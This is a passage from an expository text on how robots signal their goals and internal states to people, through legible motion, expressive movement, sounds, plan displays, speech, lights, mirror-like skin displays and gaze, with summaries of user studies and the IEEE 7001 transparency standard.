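The table gives a rough version of this score for the two paths, with the hand moving steadily from left to right. The end of the movement has a weight of zero, since by then anyone can see which cup the hand has reached.

| Share of the movement completed | Weight | Straight path | Bowed path |
|---|---|---|---|
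| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Weighted average | | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The planner starts with the most efficient path and changes it in small steps that raise the score. The path bows because this makes the other goal seem less probable to an observer. The bow is a form of exaggeration, one of Disney's twelve principles of animation, but nobody programmed that principle into the planner.

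The amount of exaggeration depends on the scene. If every distance in the example were half as long, the probability halfway along the straight path would be only 0.59, so the hand would have to curve more to be equally clear. With three cups in a row, the straight path to the middle one is the most legible, because a curve to either side would suggest the wrong cup. If an obstacle is nearby, the planner may move the hand closer to it than people expect to make clear which goal the hand is reaching for.

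### How far a robot should exaggerate

The score sets no limit on how far the path can stray. A detour through (5, 10) would double the length of the path to 20.6, yet raise the probability at the halfway point to 0.97. The cost of the path so far cancels out, so the modelled observer never concludes that a robot on such a strange route is doing something else, though a real person might. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore add a limit, C ≤ β, which they call a trust region because they trust the model only for paths that aren't too surprising. In the example, a maximum length of 11 would allow the smaller detour through (5, 3) and rule out the one through (5, 10).

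They tested the theory in 2013 and 2014 with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some of the 432 people recruited online stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Earlier correct answers earned higher scores and wrong answers earned nothing, whereas the sureness ratings of 2011 gave credit for confident wrong answers. Participants scored 6.75 on average for bowed paths and 5.73 for direct ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have earned about 2.5.

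Other participants first imagined how the character would reach for the object and then rated how well the video matched. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human, as the theory predicts, but not for HERB. The team then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the side, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a serious difficulty for the approach, because the formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, and people may have quite different ideas of that for an unfamiliar machine.

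A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the limit β for the dot. Legibility rose until β reached 40, in the units of the team's cost measure, and then levelled off. Many viewers of the most exaggerated path answered either almost at once or only at the end, which suggested the middle was confusing. The researchers therefore showed 90 people only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the path with β = 40 were more confident and more often right than those who saw the path with β = 320, and they were less inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, conclude that motion outside the trust region confuses people and makes them less confident about the robot's intent.

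Later researchers have tried to learn from data what the original planner took from a formula. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), some train robots by reinforcement learning to score well on legibility, and others train models to predict which goal a human observer will infer. More recent planners use diffusion models, which generate a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a planner that lets a designer set how legible the motion is, from low to high, but tests it only in simulated reaching, without human observers.

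The designer also has to decide what the observer most needs to infer. Someone who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know which side it will pass on and has little use for its final destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) therefore distinguishes legibility of the passing side from legibility of the goal.

### Expressing more than a goal

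Where a movement will end is only one of the things people want to know about a robot. At Apple, Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, designed movements that were also meant to convey attention, attitude and emotion. Their robot looks like a desk lamp, with a jointed arm and a head that contains a light, a projector and a camera. They describe the aim as finding the movement τ with the highest value of:

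F(τ) + γ × E(τ)

F is the movement's functional utility, or how well it achieves the physical goal. E is its expressive utility, and γ determines how much expression counts. With γ = 0, the lamp moves straight to a book and lights it, while with a higher γ it might look towards the book first. The formula was a guide, since the researchers and animators designed the test movements themselves and recorded them in advance.

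Twenty-one people watched videos of a lamp robot doing six tasks, each in a functional and an expressive version. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the expressive version 56.16 on average and the functional one 28.77. The gain was largest in social tasks such as playing music, where the expressive lamp danced and the functional one did not move. In three practical tasks, such as lighting an object for a photograph, the two versions did not differ significantly in perceived intelligence, engagement or people's willingness to interact with them.

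The ratings covered qualities such as human-likeness and sense of connection, but not whether people knew what the lamp was attending to or what it would do next. Hu and colleagues also propose measuring expressive utility by such impressions, including trust and engagement. A designer who maximizes this measure will produce a lamp that people like but may not be able to predict any better. In the photography task, one participant complained that the expressive movements made the lamp less "predictable". Another thought the way it looked at some notes was fake, because they believed its head had no camera. The head did have one, so people can reject even a plausible cue if they don't know what the robot's body can do.

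One participant saw expression even in the functional lamp, saying it "seemed to struggle" when it stretched towards a note that was out of reach. This supports the claim that people will interpret a robot's movements even if nobody designed them to be expressive.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, tested recognition directly. They wanted an arm's movement to show how certain the robot is about what it perceives. They first split the velocity v of the hand into a part along the line to the target and a part at right angles to it:

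ρ = v · ĝ

sideways part = v − ρĝ

Here ĝ is the direction from the hand to the target. If ρ is positive, the hand approaches the target, and if it is negative, the hand retreats. If the hand moves only sideways, it circles the target at a constant distance, as if to inspect it from another angle. If both parts are zero, the hand pauses. The researchers treat movement along the line to the target as a sign of commitment to the task and sideways movement as a sign of vigilance. They also add a twitch, which moves the arm's joints while the hand stays in place. They describe the details of the motion with eleven measurable quantities, such as the number of pauses and the length of a retreat.

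In an online study, 55 people watched four animated arm movements and chose from six answers. The arm meant to look confident approached directly with one pause, and 47 people recognized it. The curious arm turned to look from the side between pauses, and 29 people recognized it, while 13 thought it was hesitant. The hesitant arm paused five times and slowly retreated three times, and 34 people recognized it, while 14 thought it was fearful. The fearful arm shivered and pulled back abruptly, and 38 people recognized it. Bector and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have assigned some labels by elimination because they saw all four movements together.

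The participants then compared pairs of movements that differed in one quantity, and 13 of the 20 comparisons showed a clear preference. For example, 54 people thought an arm that retreated five times looked more hesitant than an arm that retreated once, and one thought the opposite. Some results would help a designer correct a first guess. The fearful arm in the first part of the study had one of the two highest approach accelerations, but when people compared two versions, 37 found the slower approach more fearful and 7 chose the faster one.

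Longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach made the arm look both more hesitant and more fearful, so someone who sees a longer pause learns that something is wrong but may not know which state the robot is in. The difference could matter, since a person might help a hesitant robot identify an object but step back from one that has detected a danger.

### Finding out what observers infer

A designer could try to avoid such confusion by copying human movement. Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, recorded people playing a simplified version of Geister, a board game in which players protect their blue pieces and try to get the opponent to capture their red ones. The researchers also asked eight men to deliberately show, by how they moved a piece, whether they wanted the opponent to take it. Most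 paused longer before lifting a piece they wanted to lose.

A robot arm then made similar movements in front of ten observers. When it paused for 2 seconds before lifting a piece, instead of 0.2 seconds, the observers rated it as more intelligent, but they were not significantly more likely to conclude that it wanted to lose the piece. The eight men had used the pause as an invitation, but the robot's pause looked like deliberation.

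The speed of hand withdrawal worked better as a cue. When signalling deliberately, most of the men withdrew their hands faster from a piece they wanted to lose. Observers who watched the robot do this on video gave it a higher rating for wanting the piece to be captured. In ordinary play, however, players had tended to withdraw faster from the pieces they wanted to keep, so a designer who copied natural behaviour would have chosen the opposite cue.

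These findings need replication. The observers rated seven qualities for each of six changes in timing, which makes 42 comparisons with the physical robot and another 42 on video. Chance alone would produce about two results below p = .05 in each set. The study found two such results with the physical robot and one on video.

A robot can ask people what they infer from its cues instead of guessing. Roy, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration*, did this with sounds for three states: accomplished, progressing and stuck. They made 27 sounds by combining three settings each for tempo, number of beats in a loop and pitch bend. The robot played a sound for one of the states, and the listener said which state the robot seemed to be in and how confident they were, from 0 to 10. The sound's reward was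 the listener's confidence if the answer was correct, and the negative of that number if it was wrong. For example, if someone heard a sound for "stuck" and answered "accomplished" with a confidence of 8, the reward was −8.

For each state, the algorithm then chose the next sound a by finding the highest value of:

Q(a) + 0.5 × √(2 log t / N(a))

Q(a) is the estimated reward for the sound, t is the number of steps so far, and N(a) is the number of times the algorithm has tried that sound. The second term is large for sounds it has rarely tried, so they get another chance. The reward also addresses the problem that the 2011 experiment revealed, because a sound that makes people confidently wrong gets the lowest possible score.

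The 24 participants recognized the states significantly better after the learning phase. They also improved with a second robot, which applied the same settings to a basic sound that wasn't used in the learning. Falling pitch generally came to mean "stuck", rising pitch "accomplished", and level pitch "progressing". The algorithm needed about 39 steps in one group of participants and 41 in the other when it began with no information about people's preferences. When it began with sounds that earlier users had suggested, it needed about 16 and 18.

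The study had no comparison group that listened for as long without having the sounds adjusted, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Several participants also found the process long and repetitive. This process might suit a robot that works with the same few people every day, but passengers who meet a cleaning robot at an airport cannot spend even 16 steps teaching it. Such a robot would have to use sounds that most people already understand, or labels such as text.

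### A cue with no state behind it

Critics who accept these results can still object that an authored cue may not reflect any internal state. Apple's lamp leaned towards objects to show curiosity, but its designers had recorded the movement beforehand. Bector and colleagues likewise set the pauses and retreats by hand, and acknowledge that their model does not yet compute them from what the robot perceives. If a factory robot hesitated regardless of how uncertain it was, workers would learn to help it at the wrong moments, or to ignore it when it needed help.

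Takayama and colleagues have a partial answer. The robot's control software can trigger a display of forethought before a task, then check whether the task succeeded and trigger the matching reaction.

How well this works depends on what triggers the cue. Suppose a show of forethought lasts two seconds but planning takes ten. If the animation starts with the planning and plays once, the robot will then stand still for eight seconds and look idle, which is the problem the team set out to solve. The cue would have to continue until the planner finished. Reactions have a different limitation, because the software can respond only to what it has detected. A robot that wrongly registers a drink as delivered will look happy as it rolls away. That cue accurately shows the robot's internal state, and a customer still waiting for the drink can at least see the robot's mistake.

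Legible motion is easier to defend. Engineers chose the bow in the hand's path for its effect on observers, but it is still a grounded cue because the goal that shapes it is also the goal the hand will reach. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to a robot that helps a person steer it. The robot infers from the person's commands which object they want, and moves in a way that shows its inference. When people can see that the inference is correct, they can let the robot finish by itself. In tests with a physical robot, legible motion reduced users' effort by 27% but increased the average task time from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds. It should also reveal a wrong inference sooner, while there is still time to correct it.

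The answer is weakest for states that the robot doesn't compute. If nothing in the controller corresponds to curiosity, no trigger can make a curious look accurate. Uncertainty is more promising, since some vision systems estimate the uncertainty in their outputs. Bector and colleagues propose using such estimates to control the arm's pauses and retreats. They would then have to test whether people still recognize hesitation when its strength varies with the robot's uncertainty, and not only in four movements prepared in advance.

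## The case for plain machine signals

Bector and colleagues want a robot arm to look hesitant, much as Breazeal wanted Kismet to look afraid. Both designs borrow cues from people and animals because observers already know how to read them. Some roboticists worry that someone who recognizes a frightened face may also credit the robot with the rest of a mind, including memories and feelings that its controller lacks. They would prefer plain machine signals, such as a screen showing the robot's current plan, an announcement of its next action or an indicator light.

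People readily see a mind in a robot. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, note that people over-identify with machines even to their own detriment. They cite a study in which six-month-old babies attributed goals to a humanoid robot, which suggests that education will not easily change this tendency. Wortham and colleagues therefore want designers to make the robot's workings visible.

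### What the UK principles require

In 2010, at a meeting held by two UK research councils, a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them. Under the fourth rule, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and "instead their machine nature should be transparent". Bryson recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the academics at the meeting agreed to a striking degree that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their "charismatic nature", combined with people's eagerness to invest their own identity in them.

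Rule four still allows a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, which the drafters consider desirable at times, as long as anyone who deals with the robot can find out what it really is. They compare finding out to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, and suggest a visible bar code or a register that lists what each robot does. A parent could use a bar code to learn what a toy was built for, but it wouldn't help a pedestrian predict which way a delivery robot is about to turn. The rule covers what kind of thing the robot is, so a designer who wants people to predict its behaviour has to provide more information.

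### A robot with its plan on a screen

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson used R5, a cheap robot on tracks that searched a pen for people. Its controller chose between six goals, which they call drives. Each drive had a priority and a condition that triggered it, and it could interrupt drives with a lower priority. From highest to lowest priority, the drives were to sleep, protect the motors, scan ahead while moving, detect a human, back away from a close obstacle, and roam.

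Some conditions were fairly intricate. The priority of sleep started very low and rose with time, and R5 slept only near an obstacle so that nobody would trip over it in the open. It detected a human only if it had travelled some distance since the last detection, was close to something, and sensed heat. It then moved about and flashed coloured lights to get the person to walk in front of it, which kept its heat sensor active and confirmed the detection.

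As R5 ran, its planner sent a wireless report of every element it executed. A program called ABOD3 drew the plan as a diagram and highlighted the active elements. The display was a grounded cue because the planner's own activity determined which labels lit up. The team hid the lower levels of the plan, so viewers mainly saw the names of the six drives. Nobody explained the diagram to them.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 and a researcher, and 23 of them also saw the display, synchronized with the robot's behaviour. In the second, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes, 27 of them with the display switched on. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know who had seen the display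 scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. For the video, the team discarded the question about stopping, which was meant to be about sleep, because most people thought it referred to R5's brief pauses to scan. This left a maximum score of 6.

| | Video, robot only | Video, with display | In person, robot only | In person, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
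| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

Accuracy rose by more than 80% in both experiments (p = .0065 and p = .0013). People who watched the video with the display described the robot much better but were not significantly more likely to say they understood it. By contrast, the animated forethought in the 2011 study made viewers more confident but did not detectably improve their accuracy.

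The answers about thinking fit poorly with the view that machine signals discourage people from seeing a mind. Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make viewers less inclined to say the robot was thinking. It made online viewers more inclined to say so (p = .050), though the difference in person was not significant. The researchers suspect that viewers had assumed moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how much planning it took. "Thinking" may also be a reasonable word for a machine that keeps choosing between six goals, and viewers who saw the display did not rate R5 as significantly more intelligent.

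Viewers were more accurate because the words "Detect Human" on a screen are nearly a description of the robot's task. If the words light up when the coloured lights flash, they also help to explain the lights, as a display should. The experiments show that people can connect a label with behaviour they are watching, but not how well they could predict the robot's behaviour, because nobody asked them what R5 would do next.

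Many viewers who saw the display still misunderstood the robot. Even people with degrees in science or engineering suggested that it was mapping the room, looking for certain colours, or preparing to throw something into a bucket. The word "Sleep" lit up whenever R5 lay still with its lights off, yet only one of the 23 people who saw the display in the video mentioned sleep when asked why the robot stopped.

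Wortham reports in *Using Other Minds* (2018), a doctoral thesis on these and related experiments, that average accuracy never exceeded 59% of the maximum, which matches the score of 3.52 out of 6 at the science centre. The true share there may be lower, because the team included a reworded version of the question about stopping in the science centre analysis. Four questions at 2 points each would make the maximum 8 and the share 44%.

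More recent robots have longer plans to show. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people asked a robot to do household tasks such as setting a table. They rated it as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit its list of planned steps than when they saw no plan (p = .026). Some used the list to find where the plan departed from their request, then reworded the request. Because people could both see and edit the plan, it is hard to separate the effects of the two. The ratings also don't show how well people understood the robot. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed the users of a robot in a healthcare centre for five weeks and found a notable mismatch between how well they thought they understood it and how well they did.

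### The plan spoken aloud

A robot in a corridor usually has no large monitor beside it. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) built an augmented-reality version of the plan display for mobile devices, but a passer-by would have to take out a phone before the robot reached them. Speech requires no equipment from the observer. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot say which behaviours its planner was selecting. Listeners understood the robot significantly better than people who watched a silent one, a gain comparable to that from the visual display. Their emotional response did not change significantly.

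Speech had a stronger effect on confidence. In Wortham's thesis, people who saw a talking robot on video reported far more confidence that they understood its behaviour. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. Average accuracy stayed below 60% in all the experiments, so some of that confidence was presumably misplaced, even though the robot reported its own plan correctly.

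A planner can also switch goals faster than the robot can name them aloud, so someone has to decide which changes it should announce. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2016) proposes letting users increase or reduce a robot's reporting depending on how well they know its tasks. It also suggests building the reporting mechanism into the robot's low-level code, so that the robot has to "tell it like it is".

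### Words, lights and body movement compared

The R5 experiments compared a display with no display, but a designer also needs to know whether a sentence works better than a lamp or a lean of the body. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Online, 210 people each watched ten clips of the robot meeting a pedestrian at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move. After each clip, they predicted the robot's next action by choosing from six answers.

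Without any signal, about 14% of predictions were correct, roughly what random guessing would produce. The figure was 44% with body movements such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, 58% with indicator lights, 82% with a spoken phrase and 88% with the same phrase as text. Adding a second channel to the lights, speech or text did not make predictions more accurate.

The test favoured words in several ways. The text "TURNING LEFT" is almost identical to the answer "Turn Left", and the researchers enlarged the display in the videos so that everyone could read it. They compared this text with a first attempt at body language, which they had not optimized. On a real street, people may not speak the language, hear the voice over the traffic or be able to see the screen, but they can see a robot lean from most directions.

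People's confidence did not follow their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw no signal rated their confidence in their predictions at 4.7 on average. Those who saw body movements averaged 4.2, although they were right about three times as often. Speech and text raised confidence above 5.5, and those predictions were accurate enough to justify it. A pedestrian may therefore be more sure of a robot's next move when it gives no signal than when it leans, which could be dangerous because the pedestrian is also more likely to be wrong.

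Words had a similar advantage in the study by Schreiter and colleagues, where a small humanoid announced turns far more clearly than a light strip did. However, one of the multiple-choice answers was that the robot had "announced to turn", with no mention of left or right, so a correct answer does not show that people knew which way to step aside. The humanoid also pointed and turned its head, so the result cannot be credited to speech alone.

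Schreiter and colleagues tested one message both with and without speech. The robot stopped in front of an obstacle, and the humanoid pointed at it and, in the version with speech, asked people to clear the way. The researchers counted "error" as the correct reading, which 54% of people chose with speech and only 28% without it. Without speech, some people took the gestures for a request for attention. A pulsing red light did best, with 77%. People learn early in life that red means something is wrong, so the light needed no further explanation.

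But a pulsing red light also signaled an internal fault, so someone who interpreted it correctly would not know whether to call a technician or push the obstacle aside. The spoken message contained that information, but someone who heard it and chose "tried to get attention" was marked wrong, even though they may have known what to do. Although the light conveyed the category better, speech was better suited to telling people how to help.

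The light strip also lost more readability than the humanoid when the study moved from online videos to a museum, which had noise, distraction and a range of viewing angles, but its signal for idling did about as well in both places. Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for the robot's status and a combination of channels for its intentions. This seems sensible, though their comparison supports it better for faults and turns than for the many states they did not test.

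### Showing where a robot will touch someone

Some messages are awkward to put into words or lights. A care robot that is about to take hold of someone's left forearm has to convey where the contact will be on the person's body, which part of its own body it will use, and which of them should move. In *Mirror Skin*, Wagmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose covering the robot with a high-resolution display. Before contact, the relevant part of the robot shows a live image of the part of the person it will meet, as a mirror would. A small portrait of the robot or the person indicates who should initiate the touch.

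Seven robotics and design experts tried early versions in virtual reality. They found the plain mirror image ambiguous because it showed too much of the body, so the team outlined the target and removed the background. The experts also liked a coloured signal that started at the robot's chest and spread to the mirror, since people might otherwise overlook an image on a fingertip.

In the main experiment, also in virtual reality, 12 people each identified 72 intended touches. In one condition, the robot gestured towards the place it intended to touch and looked at it. In the other two, it used the mirror, standing still in one and moving in the other.

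| | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture and gaze | 82% | 5.12 s |
| Mirror, robot still | 97% | 2.29 s |
| Mirror, robot moving | 94% | 2.93 s |

Gestures failed mainly when the robot reached for the person, because people could not tell whether it was aiming for the forearm or the upper arm. The mirror avoided this problem and was also faster, partly because it showed all the information at once, whereas people had to wait for a gesture to unfold.

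These are the best results for any machine signal discussed here, but they were obtained under the easiest conditions. The participants were between 22 and 31 years old, received an explanation of each signal, practised with it, and had nothing to do but watch the robot, which always stopped before contact. A patient who is in pain or looking at a nurse might miss the image. Still, the experiment shows that a signal can be easy to recognize without imitating human expression. This one was easy to recognize because people already know what their own arm looks like.

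### What the observer has to supply

A display helps only people who look at it, and R5's viewers had been invited to sit and watch. Wortham later gave the robot a simple bee-like cover and found that it distracted people from the signals meant to explain the robot, so those signals improved understanding less. This supports the case for a plain appearance. But the cover itself made people's descriptions more accurate, apparently because they watched the robot more closely. It also made R5 seem more intelligent and likeable, although the robot behaved almost the same as before. An animal-like body can therefore help people understand a robot while also leading them to overestimate it.

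Many machine signals also have to be learned. Cohen and colleagues introduced their signals with a diagram and an example before the test, but a robot on a street cannot do that for each pedestrian. Designers can reduce the problem by borrowing familiar signs. In *See What I Mean?*, Ebisu, Yu and colleagues (2025) put icons modelled on street signs and emoticons on the screen of a small robot, Cozmo, and compared them with cartoon eyes. They recruited 37 passers-by in a university building to steer the robot through a maze. Only the robot could detect the walls and only the person could see the fire hazards, so each needed the other's information.

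People understood the icons better than the eyes. Asked afterwards what each display had meant, they scored 1.40 out of 2 for still icons and 0.84 for still eyes. Yet they completed 71% of the mazes with still eyes (12 of 17 attempts) and 56% with still icons (9 of 16), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The robot's inability to detect the fires may also explain it. Its suggested next move was sometimes wrong, and a person who understood the icon and followed it would then have sent the robot into a fire. People therefore need to know what information the robot lacks as well as what its signals mean.

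Even on a robot without a face, a plain label can mislead. "Detect Human" suggests that R5 recognized people, but it responded to heat, and the researchers note that an animal would also have triggered the same response. The label accurately showed which drive was active, but it used a word from human perception, just as "fear" uses one from human emotion.

### From the plan to the reason

R5's display also omitted the reasons for its choices. When "Sleep" lit up beside a wall, a viewer could not see that the sleep drive's priority had been rising for some time, or that the robot would have kept going in an open space. So the viewer knew what R5 was doing but had little basis for predicting when it would do it again.

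The technical standard IEEE 7001-2021 comes from IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Its general principle is that people should always be able to find out how and why a system came to act as it did (IEEE, 2022). *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article by the association's standards body, illustrates the need for this with data recorders in cars, which showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

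Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft that they helped to write. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and presented in a form that the recipient can understand. What counts as transparent depends on who needs the information, so the draft has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users of robots, the levels are:

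1. a manual that describes how the robot will behave in different circumstances
2. an interactive visualization or simulation in place of a written manual
3. a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
4. a function that answers "what would you do if … ?"

The draft left level 5 undefined. For the public, level 1 requires that people be unlikely to mistake the system for anything but a machine, and that it identify itself when an interaction begins. The scale for accident investigators separates plans from reasons most clearly. At level 3 the robot must record its high-level decisions, and at level 4 it must also record the reasons for them.

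None of the user levels requires a live display like R5's. A manufacturer can comply by reaching level 1 for a single group, and a manual could be enough for that. The draft also does not rule out a face. In Winfield and colleagues' assessment, a fictional robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes passes level 1 for the public by announcing that it is a robot when it wakes up. They consider warning lights and sounds sufficient for a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner because it has only a few behaviours, and they do not require it to answer questions.

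The drafters acknowledge that levels 3 and 4 went beyond the state of the art in 2021, and that explanations can make people trust a system too much. The answer to "why did you just do that?" also comes only after the robot has moved. It may help a user predict what the robot will do next time, but it cannot warn someone in the robot's path.

The question "What would you do if … ?" is closer to what people need to predict a robot. In one of the drafters' examples, the user of a care robot asks what it would do if they fell. A robot with a controller like R5's could compute the answer by checking the conditions of its drives against the imagined situation and picking the released drive with the highest priority. The user could then learn the answer before a fall, when there is still time to change the settings or choose another robot.

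## Whether a robot's gaze helps people predict it

People facing a robot with a head can usually see which way the head is turned, even when they can't stop to question the robot or read a label on its screen. They may take that direction as a sign of what the robot will do next. The same inference works between people because they tend to look at a thing before they act on it.

Duarte, Raković and colleagues (2018), in *Action Anticipation*, measured how much an observer can learn from a person's glance. An actor picked up a ball and either placed it on the table or gave it to someone, to the left, in the middle or to the right. Fifty-five people watched videos that stopped at different points and chose between the six possible actions. When a video ended just after the actor's eyes had moved to the goal, before the head or arm had moved towards it, viewers chose correctly 50% of the time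 (chance was 17%). They got the direction right 85% of the time (chance was 33%), but did little better than chance at telling placing from giving (60% against 50%). They tended to assume that the actor would put the ball on the table, even in videos that ended before any cue.

Observers also respond to a glance without deciding to. In a classic experiment that Belkaid describes, a face on a screen looks left or right, and then a target appears on one side. People typically respond faster if the face looked towards that side. Belkaid reports that other researchers reproduced this effect with iCub, a humanoid robot whose eyes can move. But the effect is less dependable with robots than with people. Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes*, cite three studies of it. In one, a robot's gaze did not shift people's attention automatically.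 In another, it did so only after eye contact. In the third, the effect depended on whether people believed the robot could see the target.

### What moves the eyes

People have to move their eyes because only the centre of the retina gives a sharp image. A robot needs to move its eyes only if it is designed that way. Kismet, the robot head with the computed emotions, needed eye movements because of how its cameras were arranged, as Breazeal, Edsinger and colleagues describe in *Social Constraints on Animate Vision*. Each eye contained a camera with a narrow but detailed view, while two wide-angle cameras between the eyes moved only with the head.

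From the wide view, the software computed an attention map, which gave every part of the image a score. In simplified form, the score was a weighted average of three features:

attention = w₁ × skin tone + w₂ × bright colour + w₃ × motion

The weights depended on the robot's drives and current behaviour. When Kismet was looking for people, for instance, skin tone counted for more. Habituation lowered the score of anything the robot had been looking at for a while, so its attention eventually moved on.

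In an invented example, a face scores 0.8 for skin tone, 0.2 for colour and 0.1 for motion, while a toy block scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0. With equal weights, the face gets 0.37 and the block 0.33, so Kismet looks at the face. If someone shakes the block, raising its motion score to 0.6 and its total to 0.53, Kismet looks at the block instead. But suppose Kismet is looking for people, and skin tone has a weight of one half and the other two one quarter each. The face then gets 0.48 and the shaken block 0.43, so Kismet keeps looking at the face.

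Once Kismet's eyes had turned, the controller used their detailed view for tasks that the wide cameras did less well, such as finding a person's eyes. The attention system also determined what the rest of the controller responded to. Kismet's gaze was a strongly grounded cue because it followed the robot's attention and changed what the robot could perceive.

Breazeal and Fitzpatrick report in *That Certain Look* that, in early studies, people trying to get the robot Kismet's attention quickly came to rely mainly on the direction of its gaze. They decided they had its attention only once its eyes followed an object smoothly, not when it merely turned towards the object. This was a sensible test, because eyes that flicked from place to place meant that Kismet was still searching.

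Even so, Kismet's eyes did not show everything that affected its behaviour. Its wide-angle cameras could detect people it was not looking at, so someone outside its gaze could not assume that the robot had missed them. Its attention system also kept running when something else controlled the eyes. Kismet used glances to regulate turns in conversation, so an observer who saw it look away might search for something that had drawn its gaze when the robot was only starting its turn to speak.

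Other robots have a weaker link between eyes and sensors, or none. In *Social Eye Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction*, Admoni and Scassellati describe robots with fixed eyes, including NAO, that can shift their gaze only by turning their heads. They also describe faces projected onto the back of a translucent mask, which can have very expressive eyes but cannot have cameras in their pupils. In the button experiment, Leonardo had separate pairs of cameras for the person and for the buttons, so it could detect a button without turning its eyes toward it.

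Leonardo's gaze was nevertheless grounded. Whether gaze is grounded depends on what selects its target, not on where the cameras are, so a robot with cameras in its eyes can still have ungrounded gaze if a script moves them. Camera position matters when people infer what the robot can see from where it is, and eyes that only look as if they can see can mislead them.

### Two glances in a guessing game

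*Nonverbal Leakage in Robots* (Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people can use a robot's glance to work out which object it has picked. In the game, one player secretly picks one of fourteen objects on a table and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The researchers first filmed two pairs of people playing. The person who had picked an object often glanced at it very briefly just before answering.

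They then gave this habit to Geminoid, an android that looks almost human, and Robovie, a robot with a stylized, obviously mechanical face. Twenty-six students each played eight rounds with one of the robots, without being told to watch its eyes. In four of the rounds, the robot glanced at its pick for 400 milliseconds before answering two of the first three questions. In the other four, it waited just as long before answering but did not glance.

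The students asked significantly fewer questions (p = .04) and took less time (p = .02) in the rounds with glances. The pauses were equally long with or without glances, so the glances must have given the students some information.

The glances could not have given much information, because a glance across a crowded table is hard to read. In a follow-up, twelve people tried to identify which of the fourteen objects a robot or person was glancing at. They were right 32% of the time with Robovie, 40% with Geminoid and 38% with a human, compared with 7% for guessing. The differences among the three were not significant. By a rough calculation, a glance that people read correctly 40% of the time saves about 0.6 of a yes-or-no question. Singling out one of fourteen equally likely objects takes an average of log₂ 14 = 3.8 perfectly chosen questions without the glance and 3.2 with it, if the errors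 spread evenly over the other thirteen objects. The glance would save more if people mostly confused neighbouring objects, which seems likely.

Mutlu and colleagues had expected people to use the glances only with Geminoid, the more human-looking robot. The glances significantly reduced the time players needed with Geminoid (p = .05) but not with Robovie. The researchers conclude that a humanlike face makes people more likely to read intentions into a glance. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a significant result with one robot and a non-significant result with the other do not establish that the effect of the glances differed between them. Players were also faster with Robovie overall, apparently because Geminoid's appearance distracted them.

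More students reported noticing Robovie's glances than Geminoid's, but those who noticed the glances did no better than those who did not. Some of Robovie's players said in interviews that they had seen its eyes move but had not taken the movement as a sign of intention. Whether people notice a cue is therefore a poor measure of whether it helps them. Only the thirteen pet owners benefited from the glances. Mutlu and colleagues suggest that living with an animal teaches people to read nonverbal behaviour, but the finding needs replication because it was one of many comparisons in a small group.

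People designed the robots' glances, and no decision-making process in the robots produced them. The experimenters controlled the order of the picks, and an operator selected the spoken answers. The glance was accurate because it pointed to the object the answers were about. The experiment shows that people can extract information that someone has put into a robot's gaze.

### Seeing the goal before the arm gets there

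A secret pick involves no movement. But in most practical settings, people also see the robot's arm move, so gaze is useful only if it shows something the arm doesn't or shows it sooner.

After their study of the human actor, Duarte and colleagues programmed iCub to perform the same six actions. The controller moved the robot's eyes to the ball and then to the goal, which was a spot on the table when the robot was going to place the ball. When it was going to hand the ball over, its gaze switched between the person's face and the handover point. The arm followed more slowly. The same goal determined both the gaze and the arm movement, so the gaze depended on what the robot was about to do, but not on what it saw.

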